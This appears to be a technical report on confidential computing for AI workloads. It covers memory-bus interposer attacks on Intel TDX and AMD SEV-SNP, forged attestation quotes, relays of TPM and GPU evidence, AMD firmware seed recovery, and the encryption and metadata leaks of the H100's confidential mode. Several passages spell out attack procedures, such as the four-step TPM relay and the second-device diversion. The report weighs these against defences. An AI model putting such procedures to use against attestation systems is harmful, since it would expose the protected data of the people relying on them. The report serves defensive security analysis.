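Accepting quotes only from approved machines is the defence most likely to hold. Intel's signed certificate for the stolen key identifies the platform the key belongs to, and the attacker can't change the certificate. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) relies on this. A verifier with a list of approved machines will reject a quote signed with a key from any other machine. The list doesn't help if the key came from a machine on it, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the listed machines. The list therefore protects the hospital against outsiders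 but not against a cloud company that attacks its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues add a TPM as a second root of trust, so that a forger needs more than the CPU's key.

Another possibility is for the GPU's signed report to include the identity of the CPU at the other end of its session. If the attacker used a rented H100 in a distant data centre, its report would then contain the wrong CPU identity, and the hospital could see the mismatch. The attacker would need a GPU that accepted the stolen identity, which might be easy for someone who owned both the GPU and the server the key was stolen from. NVIDIA's published claims have no field for the CPU's identity.

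The hospital could also try to bypass the CPU by encrypting its notes to a key that only the GPU holds. On today's hardware this wouldn't protect them for long, because the GPU executes the driver's commands, and an attacker who controls the driver can make it decrypt the notes and send them back. To prevent this, the GPU would have to measure the program it was running, report that measurement and refuse to run any other program. The H100's report covers its firmware and configuration, not the customer's program.

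### The vendors' answers

According to CyberInsider, the researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, and all three acknowledged the findings. On 28 October, Intel published a notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. In it, Intel maintained its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. In its notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also called them out of scope and therefore planned no mitigations. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a notice.

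In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) has since rated confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial". The encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext once, for example by removing the memory modules, but not against someone who watches it change. Intel also offers a mode that adds an integrity check to each piece of memory. It recommended this mode against some related attacks, disclosed a few weeks before TEE.fail, that alter how memory is addressed. The mode doesn't stop an attacker who only reads the bus, so a hospital that insists on it is still exposed to TEE.fail.

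Software can make the bus harder to read by mixing random values into sensitive data. Intel warns that adding them a single time just enlarges the attacker's dictionary. The values have to change on every write, which takes extra memory. This might protect a few keys but would be a poor way to protect a whole language model. No firmware update will fix the encryption itself. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode can't change the memory encryption engine. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

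NVIDIA's white paper, by contrast, puts interposers in scope. That may be right for the link to the GPU, where the session keys encrypt everything. But those keys are also stored in the confidential VM's memory on the CPU side, which Intel and AMD don't promise to protect from an interposer. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's threat model will expect more than the combined system provides.

### Whether physical attacks belong out of scope

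Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a large cloud company. Its data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and attaching a device to a running server would leave traces and probably involve several people. The Ritual post argues that these protections make a physical attack there hard to hide, and that relying on them is sensible for most customers. Intel tells relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

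Chuang and colleagues answer that many services use this hardware so that nobody has to trust the operator. For example, they showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Many blockchain services also let any machine join if it presents valid attestation, so the operator can be an anonymous person with a server at home, where no physical security prevents access to the memory bus.

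Both sides are right about the deployments they have in mind, but they assume different attackers. The exclusion matters little if the hospital fears an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely. It removes much of the protection the hospital expected if the attacker is the company that owns the server, because the owner can always open the case. TDX protects against the host's software, but the customer has to trust the host's staff not to attach anything to the memory bus, so "the host is untrusted" is too strong a summary of what it offers.

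Research designs built on these chips have the same gap. *PAL*M* considers an attacker who tries to forge quotes by learning the signing key, but excludes memory-bus interposers and physical GPU swapping. Its guarantees about a model's properties therefore depend on someone else keeping the server room physically secure.

Operators of open networks seem to have accepted the point. The Ritual post surveys the networks that responded publicly to these attacks. All of them already restricted which operators could join or began to do so, instead of admitting anyone with a valid quote.

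### A software attack on AMD's older processors

In their defence, the vendors assume that stealing a CPU's signing secret takes physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed this to be false for AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Earlier attacks stole this secret from AMD chips by disturbing the processor's voltage with the case open. Shen and Qin used only software and the firmware that a host can replace, both of which are within AMD's own threat model.

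AMD derives its signing keys so that a flaw in old firmware shouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip holds a root seed, and the boot code hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives a value derived from s*ᵥ*. It can compute the seeds for earlier versions by hashing further, but it can't reverse the hash to reach later ones. A host that loads version 3, exploits a known flaw and steals its secret can sign as version 3 or lower, but a hospital that requires version 8 will reject the result. The process repeats for each layer of updatable firmware.

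Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then recovered the root seed, because AMD had protected the fuses that store it against reading but not properly against writing. With the root seed, a host can sign as any firmware version, so requiring the latest firmware is no longer a defence. A malicious host could pair the forged AMD quote with a relayed GPU report, as in the Intel case, though Shen and Qin did not test GPUs.

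AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, since the second step depends on the first and the first exploits a known vulnerability. This is a weak answer, because versioned keys are meant to keep a known flaw in old firmware from doing lasting harm. A host can still load the old firmware, since the boot code in the chip can't change. The attack has been shown only on Milan. A relying party that distrusts the host should refuse that generation, which it can do because AMD's certificates identify the processor family.

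### What Intel has changed

Intel's main response has been a way to record who owns a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a platform belongs to a named owner. The Ritual post describes the tools as not yet available, but by July 2026 Intel had released open-source programs to create and check these statements. A verifier can now ask for a cloud company's endorsement of the chip as well as a valid quote.

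Resetting the platform after a theft does not invalidate its old endorsement. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's program makes each one valid for five years by default. The owner can reset the platform to give it a new identifier, so that the old endorsement no longer matches the machine. But the thief still has the old key, the old certificate and perhaps a copy of the old endorsement, which all still match one another. The verifier would accept them until the endorsement expired, the owner revoked the certificate that signed it, or Intel revoked the stolen key's certificate. Neither the owner nor Intel can act before learning of the theft. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep validity periods short, and the hospital can set its own maximum age for an endorsement.

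## Checking which machine and site the evidence came from

A relay works with any genuine H100, even a rented one. But if the hospital knows which server its VM runs on and which GPUs are in that server, a relayed report has to come from one of those few GPUs. An attacker who can't reach them fails, even with a forged CPU quote.

The CPU half of this check works on current hardware. Intel's certificate for each platform contains a unique Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), and AMD's reports contain a similar Chip ID. Neither identifier shows a location, so the hospital still needs someone to tell it where the machine is.

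### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues call their design Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). In it, the cloud company vouches for the site through a second chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* had already used the phrase "data center execution assurance" for a statement from a cloud company's own attestation service that the VM is inside the company's protected building.

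The second chip is a TPM, as in Parno's cuckoo attack. It keeps boot measurements in numbered registers and signs them with an attestation key. The cloud company certifies the TPM's permanent identity key. A verifier therefore traces the CPU quote to Intel and the TPM quote to the cloud company.

DCEA treats the cloud company as two parties. It trusts the hardware provider, which owns the building and servers and certifies the TPMs, but not the host manager, who runs the hypervisor and may be a different firm. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose more in reputation than it could gain. DCEA therefore helps the hospital against an intruder in the hypervisor, but the hospital has only the argument about reputation to rely on if the provider opens the server's case.

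The design covers two kinds of hosting. With a managed VM, the cloud company runs the hypervisor and a virtual TPM (vTPM), a program that gives each VM its own TPM. The company also controls the certificates behind the vTPM, so the evidence can be trusted only as far as the company can. Rezabek and colleagues call this the weaker guarantee.

With bare metal, a tenant rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor. The hospital might buy its summaries from a start-up that rents such a server. The start-up then controls all the host software, but the physical TPM belongs to the cloud company. The protocol runs as follows:

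1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) measures the hypervisor, the vTPM program and a small attestation agent into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The vTPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
3. Software in the confidential VM puts a hash of the vTPM's public key in the report data of its CPU quote.
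4. The verifier checks that both quotes are fresh, that the key in the report data signed the vTPM's quote, that the two sets of measurements agree, and that the certificates lead to Intel and the cloud company.

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five providers they surveyed that supported both kinds of hosting. They reported a total time of about 0.6 seconds with a vTPM. A physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds for a single quote.

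### Matching the two sets of boot measurements

Both the CPU and the vTPM record what the confidential VM loads as it boots, so their records should agree.

| TPM registers | What they cover | Counterpart in the TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtual firmware image | Launch measurement |
| 1 and 7 | Firmware data and settings | Runtime register 0 |
| 2 to 5 | Kernel, initial disk image and boot parameters | Runtime register 1 |
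| 8 to 15 | Operating system programs | Runtime register 2 |

The values don't always match directly, so software in the VM may have to rebuild them from the TPM's event log, which took about 0.2 seconds in the prototype. Vendors also fill the registers differently. According to Phala's documentation, runtime register 0 holds the kernel and register 1 holds its command line, so a verifier that applied the table above to a VM running Phala's dstack would compare the wrong values. SEV-SNP records only a launch measurement, so DCEA doesn't yet work on AMD. Arm's design has suitable registers, but Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commercial hardware that implements it.

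Two servers running the same firmware, kernel and hypervisor produce the same values. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the comparison as a check on software. They identify the machine by the TPM's certificate and the hardware identifier in the CPU quote.

### The mix-and-match proxy attack

The main threat to this design is a relay of TPM evidence. The host manager runs the confidential VM on a server at home, where a device on the memory bus can read the VM's secrets. The manager also rents a server from the cloud company. When the VM asks its TPM for a quote, the host forwards the request to the rented server. The hospital gets genuine CPU and TPM quotes, but from different machines.

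DCEA's main defence is the key hash in step 3. If the VM hashes the key of its local vTPM, a quote signed by a remote vTPM won't match. But the VM needs some way to know which key is local, and in the formal version of the protocol it receives the key from the host, along with the quote. That leaves an opening:

1. The attacker runs the expected VM image on both servers, with the approved hypervisor on the rented one.
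2. The hospital sends its nonce to the VM at home, which asks the host for a TPM quote containing that nonce.
3. The host poses as a customer, sends the same nonce to the rented VM and receives a full set of evidence.
4. The host gives the TPM quote and key from that evidence to the VM at home, which hashes the key into its own CPU quote.

The nonces and the hash then match, both VMs have the same measurements, and the certificates are genuine. The published description doesn't appear to rule this out. For privacy, Rezabek and colleagues suggest making the comparison inside the VM and releasing only a yes or no. That would make step 3 harder, because the rented VM would no longer release its TPM quote.

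A surer fix is for the cloud company to publish which CPU sits beside which TPM. The verifier could then look up the PPID from the CPU quote and find that the server at home isn't listed. *Mind the Gap*, a post from Flashbots, where several of the researchers work, suggests time limits to expose long forwarding paths. These would catch only slow relays, because a physical TPM takes half a second to respond and that time varies, while forwarding a message within a city takes a few milliseconds.

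### The six attacks

Rezabek and colleagues list six attacks and consider the relay the most important, because the other five mostly serve to prepare or hide it.

| Attack | What the host manager does | Relevant to a managed VM | Relevant to bare metal | DCEA's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Relays TPM requests to another machine | No | Yes | Nonces, the key hash and the sealed key |
| A2 | Forges a TPM quote or inserts false measurements | Yes | Yes | The key won't sign if the host software has changed |
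| A3 | Hides a mismatch between the TPM's and CPU's measurements | Yes | Yes | The verifier compares them |
| A4 | Intercepts traffic between the VM, the vTPM and the physical TPM | No | Yes | Signatures reveal any change |
| A5 | Substitutes another TPM's certificate or another attestation key | No | Yes | The certificate chain and the key hash |
| A6 | Runs an altered vTPM program | No | Yes | Registers 17 and 18 change, so the key stops working |

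The four "No" entries depend on the assumption that the cloud company runs its host software honestly. Elsewhere, Rezabek and colleagues treat that software as hostile. If the hospital does too, all six attacks apply to its managed VM, and the hospital has no TXT measurement of the hypervisor with which to detect them.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses universal composability, which compares the real protocol with an ideal, here a CPU that can attest its own location. The argument is that no outside observer could tell the two apart. The theorem covers a static attacker, who controls the host and chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts.

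It also assumes that CPU and TPM signatures can't be forged, that the CPU isolates VMs correctly, that the cloud company issues valid certificates to genuine TPMs, and that nobody tampers with the hardware. The proof therefore doesn't cover a CPU quote signed with a stolen key. An attacker with such a key would still need a TPM quote, but could try to borrow one from a rented server.

Two steps in the proof deserve more scrutiny than the theorem's wording suggests. One applies a transformation of signatures that is a conjecture in the underlying framework. The other deals with relays and rests on the claim that an attacker can't use a sealed key on another machine. That claim doesn't seem to help against the four-step attack above, because the key never leaves its own machine.

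### What a GPU would add

DCEA doesn't cover GPUs. Its measurements, certificates and attack list all concern the CPU, the TPM and the host software.

The bare-metal version could still help against a relay on the bus, because that attack needs a hypervisor that answers in the GPU's place, and TXT measures the hypervisor. If the hospital recognises the measurement of a hypervisor that passes physical devices straight through, a host manager can't install a different one without changing registers 17 and 18. This wouldn't detect an emulator plugged into the PCIe slot or a hypervisor compromised after start-up.

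To cover the GPU properly, the cloud company would have to sign a statement linking the server's TPM and CPU to the certificates of its GPUs. The VM would also have to put the GPU's public key from the SPDM session into its report data, so that the verifier could look for that key in the statement. As a separate check, the host's attestation agent could read each GPU's certificate itself and have the TPM sign the result. None of this needs new hardware, but every GPU reset or replacement would require fresh evidence.

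### Lists of known machines

Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a simpler way to check the site without the TPM, by looking up the CPU in a public registry of Google's servers. A command-line tool takes the PPID from the quote's certificate and downloads the matching record, which gives the server's zone and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. An attacker who buys a server and extracts its key, as in the TEE.fail work, fails this check because Google has no record of that server.

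Google also puts a hash of the customer's project number, zone and VM instance number in an owner field of the quote. This stops someone from presenting a quote from another customer's VM, provided the quote is genuine. However, Google's tool gets the three expected values from a metadata service on the host's side. The hospital should instead supply them from its own record of the VM it created.

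Flashbots has built the registry lookup into its attestation library but notes that the lookup works only for Google. It would prefer Intel's ownership endorsements, which any hosting company can issue. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares those endorsements with DCEA and finds that they are leaner but don't cover the host's software, so a malicious hypervisor on a properly endorsed server would pass.

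The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a list that covers multiple providers. Its *Proof of Cloud Website* names two members, Secret Network and Phala Network, whose software the TEE.fail researchers used in their attacks.

The alliance publishes the program that applies the list, with a description titled *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server*. A customer submits a CPU quote, and the server:

1. verifies the quote with a tool for Intel or AMD hardware
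2. extracts the PPID or Chip ID
3. rejects the machine if its identifier is on a list of revoked machines or missing from the list of approved ones
4. returns a signed token with the machine's identifier, a label, a timestamp, a hash of the quote and its main measurements

An optional mode requires signatures from several parties. The alliance warns that the token doesn't authorise anything by itself, so the customer still has to compare the measurements with its own policy and the report data with its own challenge. The alliance builds both lists into the program, so a revocation has no effect until operators install a new build. The token has no field for a GPU, so a host on an approved machine could pair its token with a GPU report from anywhere.

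zkVerify (2025), a participant in the alliance's work, described how it added machines in late 2025. The participants ran prepared scripts, sent random challenges, verified TDX quotes as they arrived, and compared hashes of the results. A sixth machine was due a few weeks later, which gives some idea of the scale.

The main objection to any such list is that an identifier doesn't prove a machine is free of tampering. Someone could extract a server's key and then present the server to the alliance for enrolment in perfect order. Tampering after enrolment leaves the identifier unchanged. Flashbots adds that a stolen server keeps its endorsed identity until somebody resets it, and that a dishonest data centre could pass endorsed servers to an accomplice.

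This objection is correct, but the lists are still useful. The hospital can use them to exclude strangers' servers and to identify which company to hold responsible. A list is much less useful if its maintainers accept operators' own descriptions of their sites, because a dishonest operator can describe a garage as a data centre.

### Keys that only one CPU can derive

A key available only to programs on the same machine makes it possible to detect relays without a list, even when two machines run identical software and so have the same measurements. *PRA-TLS* encrypts its nonce with such a key, Intel SGX's "sealing key", which two protected programs have in common only if they run on the same machine and have the same software signer.

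One of the two programs receives the verifier's nonce, and the other serves a trusted background program that collects evidence about the computer. The researchers modelled the protocol in Tamarin, an automated prover, with relay resistance as one of four goals.

The protocol depends on a trusted Linux kernel, so it doesn't suit settings where the host controls the operating system. Its threat model also excludes an attacker who physically moves the TPM to another machine.

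The sealing key shows that two programs are running on the same CPU, but not where that CPU is, so the check would pass at any location. A list of machines and their sites can give the location, but the hospital has to trust whoever maintains it. The GPU and CPU don't share a sealing key. Someone could load a shared key into both chips during installation, but the hospital would then have to trust that person.

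### Pairing each CPU with its GPUs

A list can cover GPUs if each entry gives a server's CPU identifier together with the identifiers of its GPUs, which NVIDIA's verifier reports as `ueid`. Suppose the hospital's cloud company publishes this one:

| Server | CPU | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| A | C1 | G1 and G2 |
| B | C2 | G3 and G4 |

The hospital's VM runs on server A and should use G1. The verifier takes the CPU identifier from the certificate behind the quote and the GPU identifier from the GPU's evidence, and accepts the pair only if both are in the same row.

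| Evidence presented | Result |
|---|---|
| Genuine quote from C1, report from G3 | Rejected, because G3 is in server B |
| Genuine quote from C1, report from a GPU rented elsewhere | Rejected, because the GPU isn't listed |
| Quote forged with a key from the attacker's own server, any GPU report | Rejected, because the CPU isn't listed |
| Quote forged with C1's stolen key, report from a GPU rented elsewhere | Rejected, because the GPU isn't in C1's row |
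| Quote forged with C1's stolen key, report from G1 or G2 | Accepted |
| Genuine quote from C1, report from G2 while the VM uses an unprotected G1 | Accepted |

With the list, an attacker can borrow only the two GPUs in server A, rather than any H100 in the world. If the cloud company rents out G2 separately, an attacker with C1's key could rent it as a customer. The last row is the relay on the bus within a single server, and stopping it still depends on comparing the session key with the key that signed the report. Listing which GPU belongs to which VM would also catch this relay, but the hypervisor assigns the GPUs, so the list would have to rely on information from the attacker.

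Replacing a failed GPU means removing the old identifier, adding the new one and signing the list again. If a company has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and 5% of the GPUs fail in a year, it makes 400 changes a year. If it signs a new list every night, each replacement GPU waits 12 hours on average:

400 × 12 = 4,800 GPU-hours a year, out of 8,000 × 8,760 ≈ 70 million

The lost time is less than 0.01% of the total. The larger burden is following the procedure carefully. If someone forgets to remove a discarded GPU from the list, whoever repairs it could use it in a relay against that server. An emergency route for adding GPUs without the usual checks would give an attacker another way in.

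The first entry in the list is the hardest to get right, because enrolment is also open to relay. If the maintainer asks server A for a GPU report over the network, a dishonest host can forward the request to G3, and the list will then wrongly place G3 in server A. To prevent this, someone has to inspect the server in person or compare its parts with the manufacturer's records.

The cloud company's own staff are best placed to do that. If they maintain the list, it protects the hospital against an intruder who controls the hypervisor, as long as the signing key is kept off the hosts, but not against the company itself. Also requiring signatures from an outside group would stop the company from adding a false entry alone, but only if the outsiders inspect the servers instead of signing what the company sends them.

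No published format is ready for such a list. The endorsement format from Bronk and colleagues allows one platform identifier and one owner's name per statement, and anyone who wants to add GPU identifiers has to define a separate format.

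## Keeping data on the path to the attested GPU

Even if the hospital has the right GPU in the right server, its notes must still pass through memory that the host controls. A GPU transfers data by direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the server's memory without involving the CPU. The driver in the VM only gives it the addresses to use.

The host decides where that address leads, because the hypervisor fills in the tables that a hardware unit called the IOMMU uses to translate every device address. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that TDX and SEV-SNP separately restrict devices to VM pages that the VM has marked as shared. A malicious host therefore can't use DMA to read private memory. But the bounce buffer is shared memory, so the host can point the GPU at a different page, let another device read the buffer, or send the GPU's output to the host's own memory.

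### What a redirected transfer contains

If the driver encrypts every transfer with keys from its session with the attested GPU, the buffer holds only ciphertext, so none of this reveals the notes.

| The host's move | Result |
|---|---|
| Lets another device read the bounce buffer | The device gets ciphertext, and the host learns its length |
| Points the GPU's read at another page | The authentication tag doesn't match, and the transfer fails |
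| Sends the GPU's answer to a page of its own | The host gets ciphertext, and the driver finds no valid answer in its buffer |
| Puts an old ciphertext back in the buffer | The message counter has moved on, so the tag doesn't match |
| Returns the VM's own message as if the GPU had sent it | Decryption fails, because each direction has its own key |

The table assumes the driver completed the SPDM handshake with the attested GPU, not with an emulator, which would hold the keys itself.

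The GPU also restricts what can leave its protected memory. According to Gu and colleagues, once a compute engine has used that memory, any attempt it makes to access memory outside the protected region causes a fault. The copy engines encrypt results as they move them out. A faulty or malicious program on the GPU therefore can't write the hospital's notes directly to a page that the host can read.

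### Keys for each engine, direction and privilege level

Gu and colleagues traced what each of the session's 44 keys protects.

| Engine | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | 2 | Driver commands and the replies, one key for each direction |
| GPU System Processor | 2 | Small memory transfers, one key for each direction |
| GPU System Processor | 2 | Reports of memory faults, sent from the GPU to the driver |
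| SEC2 | 4 | Data and commands sent to SEC2, with an encryption key and a signing key for user software and another pair for the kernel |
| SEC2 | 2 | Commands to wipe GPU memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels |

Separate user and kernel keys limit the damage if a program leaks its keys. Someone who obtained a CUDA program's keys could read that program's transfers, but not the kernel driver's, which include changes to the GPU's page tables.

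A channel is a queue of work for an engine, and all the channels that use the same copy engine at the same privilege level share its keys. The message counters keep them apart. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a method that encrypts and authenticates a message together. For a key *K*, a message *P* and an initialisation vector *IV*, a 96-bit number that must be different for every message, the sender computes

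C = P ⊕ keystream(K, IV)

T = tag(K, IV, C)

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The receiver computes the tag *T* again and rejects the message if the two differ. Because the receiver takes the *IV* from its own count, a replay of message 7 fails when the GPU expects message 12.

Reusing an *IV* with the same key would be a serious fault. The host could combine the two ciphertexts, and the keystream would cancel:

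C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two messages were encrypted with the same key and initialization vector (IV), anyone who knew one message could read the other. Gu and colleagues found that each channel keeps its own counters, but they don't explain what prevents two channels with the same key from using the same values. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes call the IV "deterministic". In AES-GCM, this usually means that part of the IV identifies the sender and the rest counts messages, which would prevent a collision.

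A long session also encrypts more data with each key. When confidential mode became generally available in February 2024, customers had to relaunch the VM to get new keys, according to NVIDIA's release notes. By August 2025 the software could replace keys during a session in some modes, apparently including the single-GPU mode on Hopper, but NVIDIA still listed the feature as unsupported on Blackwell.

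This matters little at the hospital's scale. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and the chance of telling *q* encrypted blocks from random data is roughly q²/2¹²⁹. At 4 GB per second for 30 days, a link carries:

4 × 10⁹ × 2,592,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ blocks

The chance is then about 6 in 10 billion, even if one key encrypted all of it. Telling the encrypted data from random data is also much easier than reading it.

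### What a reset erases

A reset destroys the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory. Unloading the driver also destroys the keys, so NVIDIA tells customers in its operations guide to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU.

A host that forces a reset is left with an empty GPU and whatever ciphertext it had already recorded. But the reset affects only the GPU, so any plaintext that a program in the VM has left in shared memory stays there.

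### Six data paths on an H100

Encryption protects the notes only if the driver uses it everywhere. NVIDIA had to adapt a large amount of older software to confidential mode, and Gu and colleagues checked how completely it had done so. They passed one H100 through to a confidential VM and tested two software versions, with drivers from NVIDIA's 550 and 570 series. Most of their evidence comes from the instrumented driver inside the VM. To check the driver's commands, they also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host would.

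They found six paths between the VM and the GPU.

| Path | What the host can read | What the host can change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Queue positions, message sizes, sequence numbers | Queue positions |
| Small memory transfers | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones | Nothing found |
| Memory fault reports | A pointer that moves with each new report | Nothing found |
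| Unified memory | SEC2's set-up commands, their queue and completion signals | The queue and the completion signals |
| Memory wiping | The wipe commands and completion signals | The completion signals |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

#### Driver commands

The driver manages the GPU through remote calls, which it places in a queue in shared memory. Gu and colleagues logged every call and translated the log with 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's software development kit. The contents of the calls and replies are encrypted, but their headers are in plaintext. The team writes that when a message takes up more than one slot in the queue, the number of slots can reveal the type of command with high accuracy, but gives no figure.

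The queues are easy to find. A table of 129 addresses lists where the parts are, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore look for a page that begins with its own address. The test VMs had 64 GB of memory, so the search covers at most

64 × 2³⁰ ÷ 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million pages

which is little work for a server.

The host might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the queue's read and write positions. Gu and colleagues treat this as a possible partial loss of integrity, but they don't report a trial in which the GPU carried out a command out of turn. If this path uses the message counters that NVIDIA's white paper describes, the GPU should reject a repeated command, and the host would only have stalled the driver. A test on a real card could settle whether the GPU rejects such commands.

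#### Small transfers and fault reports

Some memory transfers go through the GPU System Processor instead of a copy engine. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 of them over the lifetime of a VM, 453 reads and 3,941 writes, and compared their duration with their size. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the remote call itself took up most of it, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The host could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, which is a weak signal. The team suggests making every call take the same time or adding random delays.

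To study fault reports, they wrote a program that deliberately caused memory faults. The GPU encrypts each report, but the host can see a pointer move in one of the registers that confidential mode leaves readable. They rate the risk as low because faults are rare. Faults may be less rare in programs that use unified memory, where a fault can be the normal way to fetch a page.

#### Unified memory

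Unified memory gives a program one set of addresses for data that may be in the CPU's or the GPU's memory, and the driver moves pages between them as needed. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the driver's command queues from private memory, so NVIDIA built a two-stage replacement:

1. The driver writes signed set-up commands to shared memory. SEC2 checks the signatures and creates 16 pairs of channels inside the GPU's protected memory.
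2. For each later batch of work, the driver encrypts the commands. One channel of a pair decrypts and launches them, and the other tracks their progress.

The commands in the second stage are encrypted whenever they are outside protected memory. The set-up commands are signed but not encrypted, which is reasonable because they contain no secrets. However, the queue that points to them has no protection, so the host could point SEC2 at its own commands. SEC2 should reject those because the host can't sign them. Gu and colleagues don't report whether SEC2 would also reject an old command with a valid signature.

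#### Memory wiping

When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it with zeros. SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt, so its completion signals are in plaintext and the host can fake them. The driver might then reuse memory that SEC2 hasn't wiped yet. Any leftover data should stay within the hospital's own VM, because the GPU resets and wipes everything before the next customer uses it.

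Earlier drivers signed these commands with SEC2's general kernel key. Newer drivers have separate signing and encryption keys for wiping, but they don't use the encryption key yet. Gu and colleagues guess that NVIDIA may eventually use it to hide the commands.

#### CUDA

The hospital's notes and the model's weights travel by the CUDA path. Gu and colleagues could examine this path least because NVIDIA doesn't publish its source code. They wrote a small program that allocated GPU memory, copied data to it and launched a computation. They also replaced the OpenSSL library with a version that recorded each cryptographic operation. CUDA's driver fetched the user keys for the copy engines and SEC2, and the keys it passed to OpenSSL matched keys derived from the session.

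This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts data with session keys, but it doesn't show that CUDA encrypts every transfer. The team lists five kinds of data that need protection: the user's data, the program code, its arguments, the launch settings and the command queues. They call their account of how CUDA protects these "reasoned speculation". NVIDIA promises in its white paper that everything entering or leaving the GPU is encrypted, and nothing in the study contradicts this for the user's data. The hospital is relying on NVIDIA's word for part of this protection.

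### Leaked metadata and diverted data

None of these exposures gives another device a session key, so the host can't use them to send readable notes to a different GPU. The queue positions and completion signals affect when the attested GPU does its work, and perhaps in what order. Even if the host could make the GPU run a copy command at the wrong time, the copy engine would still encrypt anything leaving protected memory.

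The metadata can still reveal something about the work. In the slides for their conference talk, Gu and colleagues conclude that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They cite two earlier attacks that reconstructed neural networks from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses, and they expect encryption to make such attacks harder. The size and timing of transfers might reveal roughly how long the hospital's prompts or summaries are, but a company trying to hide the design of its model has more to lose.

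They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither their paper nor their slides include a reply, and NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published one. In the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, a user asks how the engines involved, the copy engines and SEC2, work together, and the reply is that NVIDIA doesn't document them further.

### Software that leaves the session

The session keys protect only the data that software sends to the attested GPU through NVIDIA's driver. A program in the VM can bypass them without attacking the GPU.

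#### Plaintext in shared memory

Network cards and disks can't read private memory either, so the VM passes their data through shared buffers. The VM usually encrypts the data first, with TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for storage. If the hospital's software writes its prompts to a log on an unencrypted disk, the host can read them even when the GPU's evidence is valid.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA blocks some of the riskier shortcuts in CUDA. `cudaHostRegister`, which would let the GPU use a program's own memory directly, returns an error, as do the functions that import memory from outside CUDA. NVIDIA's operations guide lists these functions. A developer who gets one of these errors should switch to ordinary copies, which the driver encrypts, rather than share the buffer by hand.

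Plaintext buffers would also make an unprotected GPU usable from a confidential VM. A reply in the forum thread *Is it possible for an H100 without CC mode to run* explains that the CPU blocks a GPU's attempts to reach private pages. Someone could modify NVIDIA's open-source driver to mark its buffers as shared, but NVIDIA doesn't support this. A standard driver might therefore fail with an unprotected GPU instead of leaking data. The hospital shouldn't count on that, because Linux can automatically route an ordinary driver's transfers through shared buffers. The hospital also needs the CPU quote to cover the driver.

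#### Network cards that read GPU memory

GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory, and large AI clusters use it to move data quickly between servers. It doesn't work with bounce buffers in confidential mode, because the network card has no session key and the GPU's firewall blocks access to protected memory. NVIDIA listed it as incompatible in August 2025, and its operations guide still listed it as unsupported that autumn.

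The workaround can leak data. Without GPUDirect, results go from the GPU to the VM's private memory, then into a shared buffer for the network card. The GPU session protects only the first step. Software in the VM has to encrypt the results again before they reach the shared buffer, and a communication library written for a trusted private network may not do so. A hospital that spreads a model over several servers should check that its software encrypts them, because every GPU could pass attestation even if the traffic between servers were readable.

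#### A second device

The host chooses which devices the VM can see, so it can offer an extra GPU alongside the attested one:

1. The host attaches a genuine H100 in confidential mode and a second device, such as an unprotected GPU.
2. The start-up program in the VM attests the H100 and sets its ready state.
3. The language model asks CUDA for device 0. By default, CUDA puts the GPU it estimates to be fastest first, and this could be the second device.
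4. The driver sends the notes to the second device. If that device is an emulator that has completed its own handshake, the driver encrypts them correctly with keys that the host holds.

The host doesn't have to redirect any DMA, because the VM has chosen the wrong destination itself.

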